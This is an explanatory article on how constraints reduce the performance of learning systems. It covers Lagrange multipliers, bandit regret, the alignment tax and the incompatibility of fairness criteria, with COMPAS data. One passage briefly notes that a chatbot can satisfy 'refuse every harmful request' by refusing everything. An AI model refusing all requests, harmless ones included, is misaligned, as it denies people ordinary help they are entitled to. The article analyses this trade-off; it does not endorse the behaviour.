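# When Constraints on Learning Systems Cost Performance and When They Are Free

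## What it means for a constraint to cost performance

A learning system is a computer program that uses data to adjust its behaviour until it scores well on some measure, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use learning systems to decide on loans, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and chatbots are learning systems too.

The people who build or regulate learning systems usually want more than a high score. They may require a lending model to approve two groups of applicants at the same rate, or a new recommendation engine never to earn much less than the one it replaces. They may forbid a robot to enter certain areas, or require a chatbot to refuse to help with a crime. Each of these is a constraint, a condition that the finished system, or its behaviour while it learns, must satisfy regardless of the effect on performance.

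Statisticians who study fairness, theorists of sequential decision-making, and researchers in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want) have all studied how much constraints cost. Their answers range from "nothing" to "no such system can exist". Much of the apparent disagreement arises because "cost" can mean several things.

### The best of a smaller set

An optimisation problem has a set of candidates and an objective, a number the designer wants to make as large as possible. For a lending model, the candidates are all the decision rules it could learn, and the objective might be the share of applicants it classifies correctly. A constraint removes some of the candidates, and those that remain form the feasible set.

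Write X for the full set of candidates, S for the feasible set and f(x) for the score of candidate x. Take the best candidate in S. It is also a member of X, because S is a part of X. So the best candidate in X scores at least as high:

max f(x) over S ≤ max f(x) over X.

This proof uses no facts about the objective or the constraint, so it applies to a one-variable school exercise and a large language model alike. A constraint can never raise the best achievable score. It is "free" when the two sides are equal, meaning that the best score is unchanged. This happens exactly when at least one of the top-scoring candidates in X satisfies the constraint.

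People have reported constraints that improved performance. Such a gain needs a special explanation. For example, the unconstrained search may have stopped before finding the best solution, or the score on recorded data may differ from the outcome the designers care about.

### One worked example

Suppose the task is to choose x to maximise 10x − x². The expression equals 25 − (x − 5)², so its maximum is 25, at x = 5. Now suppose x must be at most c. If c is 5 or more, x = 5 is still allowed and the maximum is still 25. If c is below 5, the expression increases all the way up to the limit, so the best allowed choice is x = c.

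| Limit c | Best allowed x | Best value | Cost of the limit | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 9 | 6 |

A constraint is slack if the best unconstrained solution already satisfies it, in which case it does not reduce performance at the optimum. Whether a constraint is slack depends on the objective as well as the constraint. The limit x ≤ 4 lowers the maximum by 1 here, but it would not lower it if the curve peaked at x = 3.

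The performance loss also grows faster as the limit tightens. Once the limit c falls below 5, the loss equals (5 − c)². A limit of 4.9 reduces performance by only 0.01 because the curve is nearly flat around its peak.

The final column of the table gives the rate at which tightening the limit lowers performance. Mathematicians call this rate the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and find it by replacing the limit with a penalty. The chooser may pick any x but loses λ for each unit above c and gains λ for each unit below, so the quantity to maximise becomes 10x − x² − λ(x − c). At the best x, the slope, 10 − 2x − λ, is zero, so the best x equals c when λ = 10 − 2c. That gives λ = 2 at c = 4 and λ = 4 at c = 3. A penalty of 2 per unit therefore leads to the same choice, x = 4, as a limit of 4.

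The multiplier predicts the effect of small changes in the limit. Tightening the limit from 4 to 3.9 lowers the best value from 24 to 23.79, a drop of 0.21, which is close to the 0.2 predicted by a multiplier of 2. Tightening it from 4 to 3 lowers the best value by 3, because the multiplier rises from 2 to 4 along the way. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of university lecture notes, proves the general result that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the multiplier equals the derivative of the best value with respect to the limit. The notes also explain why the multiplier is called a "shadow price". A firm with a limited stock of some raw material would pay up to the multiplier for one more unit of it. If the firm had material left over, it would pay nothing for more, just as the multiplier of a slack constraint is zero.

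### Four kinds of cost

The table shows only one of the four ways a constraint can hurt performance, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

A set of constraints can leave no solution even when each one can be satisfied alone. For example, x ≥ 4 alone is slack, and x ≤ 3 alone lowers the best achievable performance by 4, but no x satisfies both. More data or computing power won't change that, so one of the constraints has to be dropped.

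A constraint can leave some solutions available but exclude the best ones, as x ≤ 4 does. More data doesn't help here either, because 24 is the highest value anyone could reach under this constraint, even with perfect knowledge of the curve.

A constraint can also leave the best solution unchanged but make the learner need more data to find it. The number of observations a learner needs to get within a given distance of the best solution is the problem's sample complexity. Suppose the learner doesn't know the limit and must estimate it from noisy measurements. If the limit is 6, the answer is still x = 5 and the value is still 25, but the learner has used observations to confirm that x = 5 is allowed. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so halving the error takes four times as many.

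Lastly, a constraint may increase the computation needed to find an equally good solution. Requiring x to be a whole number doesn't change the answer in the worked example, since 5 is whole. But in a scheduling problem with thousands of variables, the same requirement can turn a task that computers handle routinely into one that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. This can happen even when some whole-number schedule is as good as the best fractional one.

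A developer with enough money can buy data and computation. Nobody can buy a way around an empty feasible set.

### The finished system and the way there

Constraints also differ in whether they apply to the finished system or to its behaviour during learning. Take a program that learns to set the dose of a drug. A hospital might require that the final dosing rule keep patients below a toxic level. It might also require that no patient in the trial ever receive a toxic dose. The final rule could be the same in both cases, but under the second requirement the program can't test high doses to see what happens. It has to start from doses already known to be safe and increase them gradually.

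The difference matters only when the learner's own choices determine what it sees. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls the other case passive learning, where the learner is given data and only has to generalise from it. The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which the learner's choices determine the data. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) explains that the name comes from the slot machine. The machine has several arms, each with its own unknown distribution of payouts. In every round the player pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. Pulling the arm that has done best so far is called exploitation, and trying another in case it is better is called exploration.

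Regret measures how well the player does. If μ* is the average payout of the best arm, and μ_j(t) the average payout of the arm pulled in round t, then after T rounds the regret is

R_T = Tμ* − (μ_j(1) + μ_j(2) + … + μ_j(T)).

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives the same reward with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give nothing. A player who pulls B in 100 of 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 10.

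Exploration matters because a player who tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average can get stuck on the worse arm. One time in five, A yields 0 on its single trial and B yields 1. A's average then stays at zero and B's stays above zero, so the player never goes back to A. The loss of 0.1 a round continues forever, and regret grows in proportion to T. With good algorithms, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

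When a problem has constraints, theorists usually measure regret against the best allowed policy. This convention is sensible, but it means that regret leaves out any performance lost to the constraints themselves. With the limit x ≤ 4, for example, the benchmark is 24 per round. A learner that plays x = 4 in every round has zero regret, yet it earns 1 less per round than it could without the limit.

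### Lower bounds and upper bounds

An upper bound on regret is the most regret that a particular algorithm will have. A lower bound applies to every possible algorithm, none of which can guarantee less regret than the bound.

Herbert Robbins introduced bandit problems in 1952, and in 1985 Lai and Robbins proved the classic lower bound on regret. The bound applies to algorithms that do reasonably well on every bandit, which excludes one that ignores the payouts and happens to favour the right arm. On any fixed bandit with one best arm, such an algorithm's regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of T. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) counts an algorithm as solving the problem if its upper bound on regret matches this rate.

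The result is different if an adversary can choose the bandit after learning the number of rounds, T. The adversary picks arms so close together that T rounds are barely enough to tell them apart. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the worst-case lower bound on regret for K arms as √(KT)/20, which means a regret of at least 158 with 10 arms and a million rounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that algorithms can reach the √(KT) rate by adapting their exploration to what they have seen.

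Now suppose the learning procedure is constrained so that the player must fix the exploration schedule in advance and afterwards can use only the data from the exploration phase. A clinical trial with a rigid protocol works in roughly this way. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), every such algorithm has a worst-case regret of order T^(2/3) or more, even with only two arms. Ignoring constants, that means a regret of 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 without the constraint. The arms are no worse than before and the player may still settle on the best one, so the extra regret comes entirely from the constraint on learning.

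This comparison is also a model for proving that a constraint reduces performance, because its lower bound for the constrained problem is higher than its upper bound for the unconstrained one. Comparing two upper bounds would not prove this, because the higher one might result from a poor algorithm or a loose analysis. Proving that a constraint is free, up to constant factors, requires an algorithm that satisfies it and matches the lower bound for the unconstrained problem.

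### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers have discussed the cost of constraints since at least 2017, when the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the Arbital page *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. He compared two projects to build an AI of very great general ability, with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. He proposed that the careful project would take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He argued mostly by analogy, noting that rockets would be far cheaper if explosions didn't matter and that NASA has paid 100 times the usual cost per line for nearly bug-free code. These examples make a delay plausible, but they can't establish its size.

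The term *alignment tax* came two years later. According to Wiktionary, it comes from "Current work in AI alignment", a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, and Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", meaning the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and the most competent AI one could otherwise have.

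The wiki of the online forum LessWrong defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned one, including developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. At one extreme, "No Tax", aligning a system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other, "Max Tax", aligning it loses all performance, so people must choose between deploying an unaligned system and getting no benefit from AI. The wiki's editors expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

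Christiano also distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Paying it requires companies and governments that are willing to bear the extra cost, or some form of coordination that lets them bear it together. Reducing it means either advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or making existing kinds easier to align. In the worked example, paying the tax means accepting a value of 24 instead of 25, while reducing it means changing the problem so that x = 4 gives 25.

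In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, divided alignment taxes into three kinds: lost performance, the expense of development, and the delay before deployment. Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it uses twice the computing power, a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent, but the correct figure is 30 percent because the unaligned model would also have produced one answer for each of those tasks.

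Leike allows for negative taxes, where alignment training raises benchmark scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax can't go below zero and that the apparent gains depend on the metric. The commenter is right if the comparison is with the best unaligned system anyone could build, because a constraint can only shrink the set of systems to choose from. Leike's baseline is an actual pretrained model, which may be far from the best possible system.

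Usage has since narrowed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that a model "will inevitably sacrifice" when developers fine-tune it on safety data. This is a poor definition because it rules out in advance any safety training that leaves general performance intact. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) instead uses "safety-performance trade-offs", on the grounds that "alignment tax" conflates safety with alignment and suggests that developers who accept the loss will get alignment in return. The second objection is serious because a developer can spend heavily on safety and still end up with an unsafe system. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) found no mathematical definition in the literature and proposed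 a geometric one.

### A tax that varies with capability

All of these definitions give the tax as a single number. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, argues that it should be a function of how capable a dangerous technology has become. At each level of capability, the tax is the investment in safety needed to avert the danger, divided by the investment in capability. Both are measured in dollars or researcher-months, so a 10 percent tax means spending 10 cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability. This ratio compares inputs and doesn't measure how much worse the safe system performs.

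How the required investment grows depends on the problem. Some problems are "once-and-done". For example, the investment needed to handle noisy signals levelled off after engineers discovered error-correcting codes. Computer security is an ongoing problem, since each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes of attack. Most cases mix the two. Error-correcting codes still slightly reduce efficiency, and individual security holes often have clean fixes.

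Cotton-Barratt expects the typical curve to rise to a peak and then fall to a steady level. A powerless technology needs little safety work. As it becomes more powerful, developers have to spend resources on safety research as well as on the precautions themselves. Once it is mature, it needs a steady amount of safety work, because nothing general remains to be discovered about making it more capable or safer. The curve may also have several peaks, or none above its final level.

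Cotton-Barratt guesses that the difficulty of paying such a tax depends most on the height of the peak, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and where the curve settles. If the requirement never exceeds 0.1 percent, coordination should be fairly easy. If safety spending must at some point reach 1,000 times capability spending, meeting the requirement would take "very serious coordination". For AI, Cotton-Barratt places the peak in the period when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

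Cotton-Barratt presents these curves as conceptual sketches, with no data behind them. They still show a weakness in any single measurement of the tax, since a low figure for today's models is one point on a curve that may still be rising. Safety is also a matter of degree, so each level of acceptable risk has its own curve. Where engineers understand a hazard well, those curves lie close together, and a little more spending makes a system much safer. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody yet knows how hard the safety problem is.

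## Fairness criteria that cannot all hold at once

The best-known real case of requirements that cannot all be met at once comes from the American courts. Two sides in a public dispute applied different tests of fairness to the same risk score. Both tests were reasonable, but no imperfect score could have passed both.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their records over the following two years, counting any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

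The tool's error rates differed between the two largest groups, black and white defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 45 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend had scores of 5 or more, compared with 23 percent of white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, the tool had rated 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

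The tool's defenders asked how often people with a given score went on to reoffend, and found that the rate was about the same for black and white defendants. Even in ProPublica's figures, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with scores of 5 or more reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, separates two versions of this defence. Northpointe relied on the reoffending rate among people above a cutoff, while the criminologist Anthony Flores and colleagues relied on the rate at each score. COMPAS passed both tests, at least approximately.

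*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the dataset had raised its two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake affects the reoffending rate among high scorers but barely changes the error rates that started the dispute.

Suppose the tool scores each person from 0 to 1 for the probability of the "positive" outcome, which here means reoffending. Scores are calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who receive a score of v, a share v reoffend. They are balanced for the positive class if reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and balanced for the negative class if the same is true of non-reoffenders. For yes-or-no decisions, the two balance conditions become equalized odds, which requires false positive rates and false negative rates to be equal across groups. Predictive parity requires the positive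 predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who reoffend, to be the same in each group.

### Why calibration and balance conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can be both calibrated within two groups and balanced for both classes only if the groups have the same base rate or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

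The proof needs only averages. If 50 people in a group have a score of 0.4 and the score is calibrated, 20 of them reoffend, and their scores also add up to 20. The same match holds at every score, so the average score in a group equals its base rate, p. Now let x be the average score of the group's non-reoffenders and y the average score of its reoffenders. The overall average is a weighted mean of the two:

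(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. But if the base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p), so one value of x can satisfy both equations only if y = 1. Then x = 0, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

If two groups have reoffending rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and reoffenders' risk scores average 0.7 in both, calibration requires non-reoffenders' scores to average 0.3 in the first group and about 0.13 in the second. People who do not reoffend therefore get higher scores in the first group, and preventing that requires giving up calibration or letting reoffenders' average scores differ between the groups.

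The argument applies to any scores, whether they come from software or from a judge's private estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect estimate of a person's chance of being a carrier must be miscalibrated for one sex, give higher scores to non-carriers of one sex, or give higher scores to carriers of one sex.

When groups have equal base rates, all three conditions can hold, but requiring them can still reduce accuracy and increase computation. Giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three, but it doesn't help a judge distinguish between individuals. A more informative score may not exist, and if it does, it will usually be less accurate than the best score without the balance conditions. If everyone with the same recorded features must get the same score, deciding whether an informative one exists is NP-complete,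 so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Even two conditions can conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) considers each pair of three properties when base rates differ between groups. A calibrated score can't have the same distribution in both groups, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. A score that has the same distribution in both groups overall, and also among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders, carries no information about who will reoffend. A calibrated score whose distributions match across groups among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders must predict reoffending perfectly.

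### The same conflict in yes-or-no decisions

Courts often act on a cutoff, and for that case Chouldechova found an identity that ties the error rates together. Take a group of N people. The reoffenders number pN, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correctly flagged person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

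FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose group A has 600 people and a base rate of 0.5, group B has 1,000 people and a base rate of 0.3, and the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders, flagged | 210 | 210 |
| Reoffenders, not flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Non-reoffenders, flagged | 140 | 140 |
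| Non-reoffenders, not flagged | 160 | 560 |
| False positive rate | 140/300 ≈ 0.47 | 140/700 = 0.20 |

The first three kinds of outcome and the number of false alarms are the same in both groups. But the 140 false alarms are out of 300 innocent people in A and 700 in B.

The COMPAS counts follow the same arithmetic. In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If the tool had had the same PPV and false negative rate for white defendants as it had for black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27 percent instead of 23. About four-fifths of the gap would have remained. (These figures use the base rates before the correction to the dataset.)

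Chouldechova also shows that when a flag brings a harsher penalty, the difference in average penalty between two groups of non-reoffenders equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds ten months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in group A serve 2.7 months more on average than those in group B.

The exception for the yes-or-no version is slightly wider than perfect prediction. If PPV is 1, the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever the base rates. A tool that flags only people who will reoffend, and misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, therefore meets every condition. Few tools for predicting human behaviour will ever do this.

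### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility theorem concerns meeting the criteria together. Each is easy to meet alone: giving all members of a group that group's base rate is calibrated, and giving everybody the same score is balanced. The theorem does not cover how much accuracy is lost by meeting a single criterion. For demographic parity, the loss can be large or zero, depending on the data. A more accurate score makes calibration and balance easier to reconcile, and a perfectly accurate score satisfies both, so the theorem does not prove that fairness and accuracy conflict.

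The theorem also doesn't show which criterion to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. A judge may want a score of 0.6 to mean the same thing for every defendant, which requires calibration, while a defendant who was never going to reoffend cares about the false positive rate.

Finally, the basic form of the theorem is about exact equality, which hardly any regulator would require. If two groups have base rates of 0.30 and 0.31, the criteria still cannot all hold exactly, but the conflict may be too small to matter.

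### How much tolerance is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version too. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or reoffenders have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

At a tolerance of 1 percent, f is 0.105, so if the groups' base rates differ by more than about ten points, the score would need to be nearly perfect. At 5 percent, f rises to 0.32, so the theorem rules out much less.

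Matsui Smola and Smola give a sharper bound, which is linear in the tolerance. Suppose a score is exactly calibrated, and let the two groups' average scores differ by at most d among reoffenders and at most d among non-reoffenders. Their equation then implies that, in each group,

(1 − y) + x ≤ d / |difference in base rates|.

The left side is 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a score that gives everyone in the group the base rate. With d = 0.05, a five-point difference in base rates does not restrict the score. The left side must be at most 0.5 for a ten-point difference and at most 0.25 for a twenty-point difference.

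COMPAS fell far short of such a standard. Suppose we replace each defendant's score with the reoffending rate for their race and risk label, combining medium and high. The left side is then 0.92 for black defendants and 0.91 for white defendants, based on ProPublica's counts. To meet the standard with base rates 12 percentage points apart and a tolerance of 0.05, it would have to be 0.41 or less. Keeping all ten score levels would lower the figures somewhat, but probably not by half.

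Predictive parity is easier to combine with equal error rates than calibration is, because it applies only to the people the tool flags. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) listed combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV in whole percentages, and counted those that satisfied the identity in both groups within a tolerance. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many solutions for base rates up to 20 points apart, especially when both rates were near 50 percent.

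In the two-group example, whether each rate can be kept within five points across the groups depends on the quality of the predictor. Raising group A's PPV to 0.65 and its false negative rate to 0.35 lowers its false positive rate to 0.35, still 15 points above group B's. But with a better predictor, whose PPV is 0.85 in A and 0.80 in B and whose false negative rate is 0.3 in both, the false positive rates are 0.124 and 0.075, just under five points apart.

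The conflict mostly disappears if overall accuracy replaces PPV, because a tool whose false positive and false negative rates are equal has the same accuracy at any base rate. Bell and colleagues derived the share of all possible pairs of error rates that meet the criteria. With a tolerance γ and a base-rate difference Δ, it is 4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ², for tolerances up to half of Δ. For base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, the share is 75 percent.

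They then examined five real datasets of exam results, loans, diabetes and American census data. For each combination of prediction task and sensitive attribute, they asked whether any selection of k people could bring the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV close to parity without lowering PPV. Only 3 of the 32 combinations had no workable k. In one of these, a German exam in Ukraine, the outcome was rare and the rural and urban base rates differed by 18 points. A census task with a larger gap, nearly 21 points, was workable when 5 to 55 percent of people were selected, because its base rates were closer to a half.

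This is weaker evidence than the count suggests. The program that chose the k people could see their actual outcomes, so the result shows that a suitable selection exists, but not that a model could find one from the recorded features. Some of the solutions are also of little use, because error rates are easy to equalise when a tool misses nearly everyone with the condition. In the diabetes data, 90 percent of women and 45 percent of men had the condition, yet the criteria were compatible if the tool selected only 5 to 10 percent of patients. The experiment capped PPV at 70 percent, so a tool that selects 10 percent of patients finds at most 7 of every 62 people with diabetes.

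*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a practical method. It uses integer programming to adjust an existing model's outputs so that they satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity as nearly as possible at the same time. In the experiments, all three improved with little loss of performance. Improvement is a more modest goal than meeting a fixed tolerance, but a developer can always pursue it.

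### Changing the base rates

Making the groups' base rates equal also removes the conflict. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, transform the data to approximate a world in which a protected attribute such as race has no causal effect on the outcome. In that world, base rates are equal and all the criteria hold. The approach makes sense if the recorded differences come from past discrimination or biased labels. But if a bank uses the model on groups whose actual repayment rates differ, the theorem still applies to those outcomes.

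Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, propose achieving both equal error rates and predictive parity by changing people's behaviour. People may comply with a rule more often if the penalty for being caught is larger, so an institution that sets penalties can also influence the base rates of compliance. Their method first randomises some decisions to equalise the error rates. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until both groups comply equally often, at which point predictive parity holds too.

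The drawback is that the same decision brings a larger fine or a smaller benefit for members of one group. Many institutions already scale fines to income, but a court could hardly set sentences by race. Penn and Patty show that adding equal stakes and equal incentives to the requirements again makes it impossible in general to satisfy them all, although it remains feasible in a broad set of cases.

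### Checking the whole list first

Dai and Xiao (2025) argue in *Embracing Contradiction* that conflict between fairness criteria is no reason to drop any of them. Different criteria express the values of different people, they say, so dropping one discards both a moral view and some information about the system. They add that training on several conflicting objectives can stop a model from exploiting the quirks of any single one. They answer the objection that conflicting measures will confuse regulators by arguing that a regulator can set an acceptable range for each.

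This is a good argument for continuing to measure every criterion, but it doesn't make the criteria compatible. The ranges still have to be wide enough, and Dai and Xiao rely heavily on Bell and colleagues for evidence that modest ranges suffice. Developers may also pick a tolerance because it makes the problem solvable, even if the people who bear the errors would not accept it.

The same problem can arise with any list of safety requirements. A chatbot can meet the rule "refuse every harmful request" by refusing everything, or the rule "answer every harmless request" by answering everything. But if people with good and bad intentions send the same words, no chatbot that receives only the words can meet both rules. It makes no sense to ask how much the two rules together reduce performance until someone relaxes at least one of them, for example by allowing a small rate of each error.

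Developers need to check whether all the constraints can be satisfied together before training, because training may not reveal that they can't. Developers often replace constraints with penalties, as in the method of Lagrange multipliers, and a penalised objective has a best solution even when no solution satisfies all the constraints. That solution is a compromise that depends on the penalty weights. For fairness criteria, the check takes little work, since developers can estimate base rates from the data and choose tolerances before they build anything. Bell and colleagues released a software tool for this check.

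Matsui Smola and Smola's main result is that no finite list of criteria can certify that a system treats two groups alike. Each criterion in their framework compares the two groups' averages for some function of people's data. If the groups' data differ at all, some function outside the list has different averages, even when every function on the list has equal averages and the base rates are equal. Nobody may have reason to care about that extra criterion, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. But it does mean that mathematics alone can't justify the choice of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest, for example, that a court might put equal error rates first, while an employer might care more about selecting both groups at the same rate.

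## How much accuracy a single fairness rule costs

Even when a regulator has settled on one fairness criterion, so that several no longer conflict, meeting it may make decisions worse. To separate this loss from the burden of gathering data, assume that the decision-maker has unlimited records and therefore knows what share of people with any combination of recorded features will reoffend or repay a loan. More records of the same kind can't improve the decisions, so any remaining loss is permanent unless someone starts recording better features.

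### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best rule for a judge deciding whom to detain before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, given everything on record. Let c be the number of violent crimes that detaining one person must prevent, on average, to be just worthwhile. If c is 0.2, detaining five people must prevent one violent crime.

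Detaining a defendant prevents p crimes on average and costs c, for a net gain of p − c. The judge therefore does best by applying one threshold to all defendants and detaining exactly those with p > c. Race may help to estimate p, but it doesn't affect the gain once p is known.

Demographic parity requires the judge to detain the same share of each group. For any given share, the best choice is to detain the riskiest people in each group, so if one group has more high-risk members, its risk threshold for detention has to be higher. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the example of a threshold of 0.2 for black defendants and 0.1 for white defendants. The judge then releases a black defendant with a risk of 0.19 and detains a white defendant with a risk of 0.11. Swapping the two decisions would prevent another 0.08 violent crimes on average without detaining any more people, but it would break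 parity. The increase in violent crime under the rule comes from forbidding swaps like this one.

Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a judge detains ten people with a risk of 0.1 and releases many from the same group with a risk of 0.4. Nine of the ten would not have committed a violent crime. The judge could release all ten and detain fifteen of the higher-risk people instead, of whom nine would also have been harmless. The false positive rate stays the same, but the judge now detains six future offenders instead of one. So the best rule detains the riskiest people within each group, and the thresholds that equalise false positive rates usually differ between groups.

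The thresholds coincide only if the groups' risks happen to be distributed in the right way, which equal base rates don't guarantee. If two groups have the same average risk but one group's risks are more spread out, more of its members will be above a high threshold. A single fairness rule can therefore reduce performance even when the impossibility theorem for calibration and balance doesn't apply.

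### Estimates from Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss using ProPublica's data on COMPAS. They selected 3,377 black and white defendants who either were arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest. They trained a model to predict violent reoffending from every recorded feature except race. For each criterion, they found the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30 percent of defendants. They used 70 percent of the data for fitting and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

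| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A defendant is "low risk" here if the single-threshold rule would have released them. Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining a low-risk defendant means releasing a higher-risk one. The last column shows the relative increase in violent crime by released defendants, compared with the single-threshold rule.

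That rule produces large disparities of its own. It detains 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

The estimates are rough, because each test set had only about 1,000 people and the averages have no margins of error. The data also record arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the model overstates their risk relative to white people's, and part of the estimated loss isn't real. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent crime than for minor offences, because the racial distribution of arrests for violence is in line with victims' reports. They add that American courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to thresholds that differ by race.

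### The floor under demographic parity

A better model might lose less accuracy in Broward County, but demographic parity limits the accuracy of any model. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a predictor gives positive decisions to two groups at the same rate, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

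Take 100 people, of whom 50 will have the positive outcome. A predictor that makes 40 positive decisions must get at least 10 people wrong, however it chooses the 40. In general, if a group's base rate is p and the predictor gives positive decisions at rate q, its error rate in that group is at least |p − q|. Demographic parity means that q is the same for groups A and B, so

error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − q| + |q − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

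Finally, by the triangle inequality, the distance from p_A to p_B through q is at least the direct distance. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.1 or more. The proof uses no facts about the features or the algorithm, so better data can't lower this bound.

A predictor with perfect foresight can reach this floor. If it sets q at 0.4, it wrongly denies 10 of every 100 people in A and wrongly approves 10 of every 100 in B. Allowing a small gap between the two rates of positive decisions lowers the floor by the size of that gap, so a tolerance of 0.05 reduces it from 0.2 to 0.15.

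The sum weights both groups equally, whatever their size. Suppose B makes up 10 percent of the population. With q at 0.5, the predictor makes no mistakes in A and gets 20 percent of B wrong, for an overall error rate of 2 percent. A developer who reported only the overall rate would hide most of the harm.

The floor also doesn't measure how much error parity adds, because an imperfect predictor makes errors anyway. Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on the Adult dataset, which uses records from the 1994 US census to predict whether people earn at least $50,000 a year. The base rates are 31.0 percent for men and 11.3 percent for women, so the floor is 0.197. An ordinary neural network with no fairness requirement had error rates that summed to 0.275. Because that is above the floor, the theorem allows for parity with no added error.

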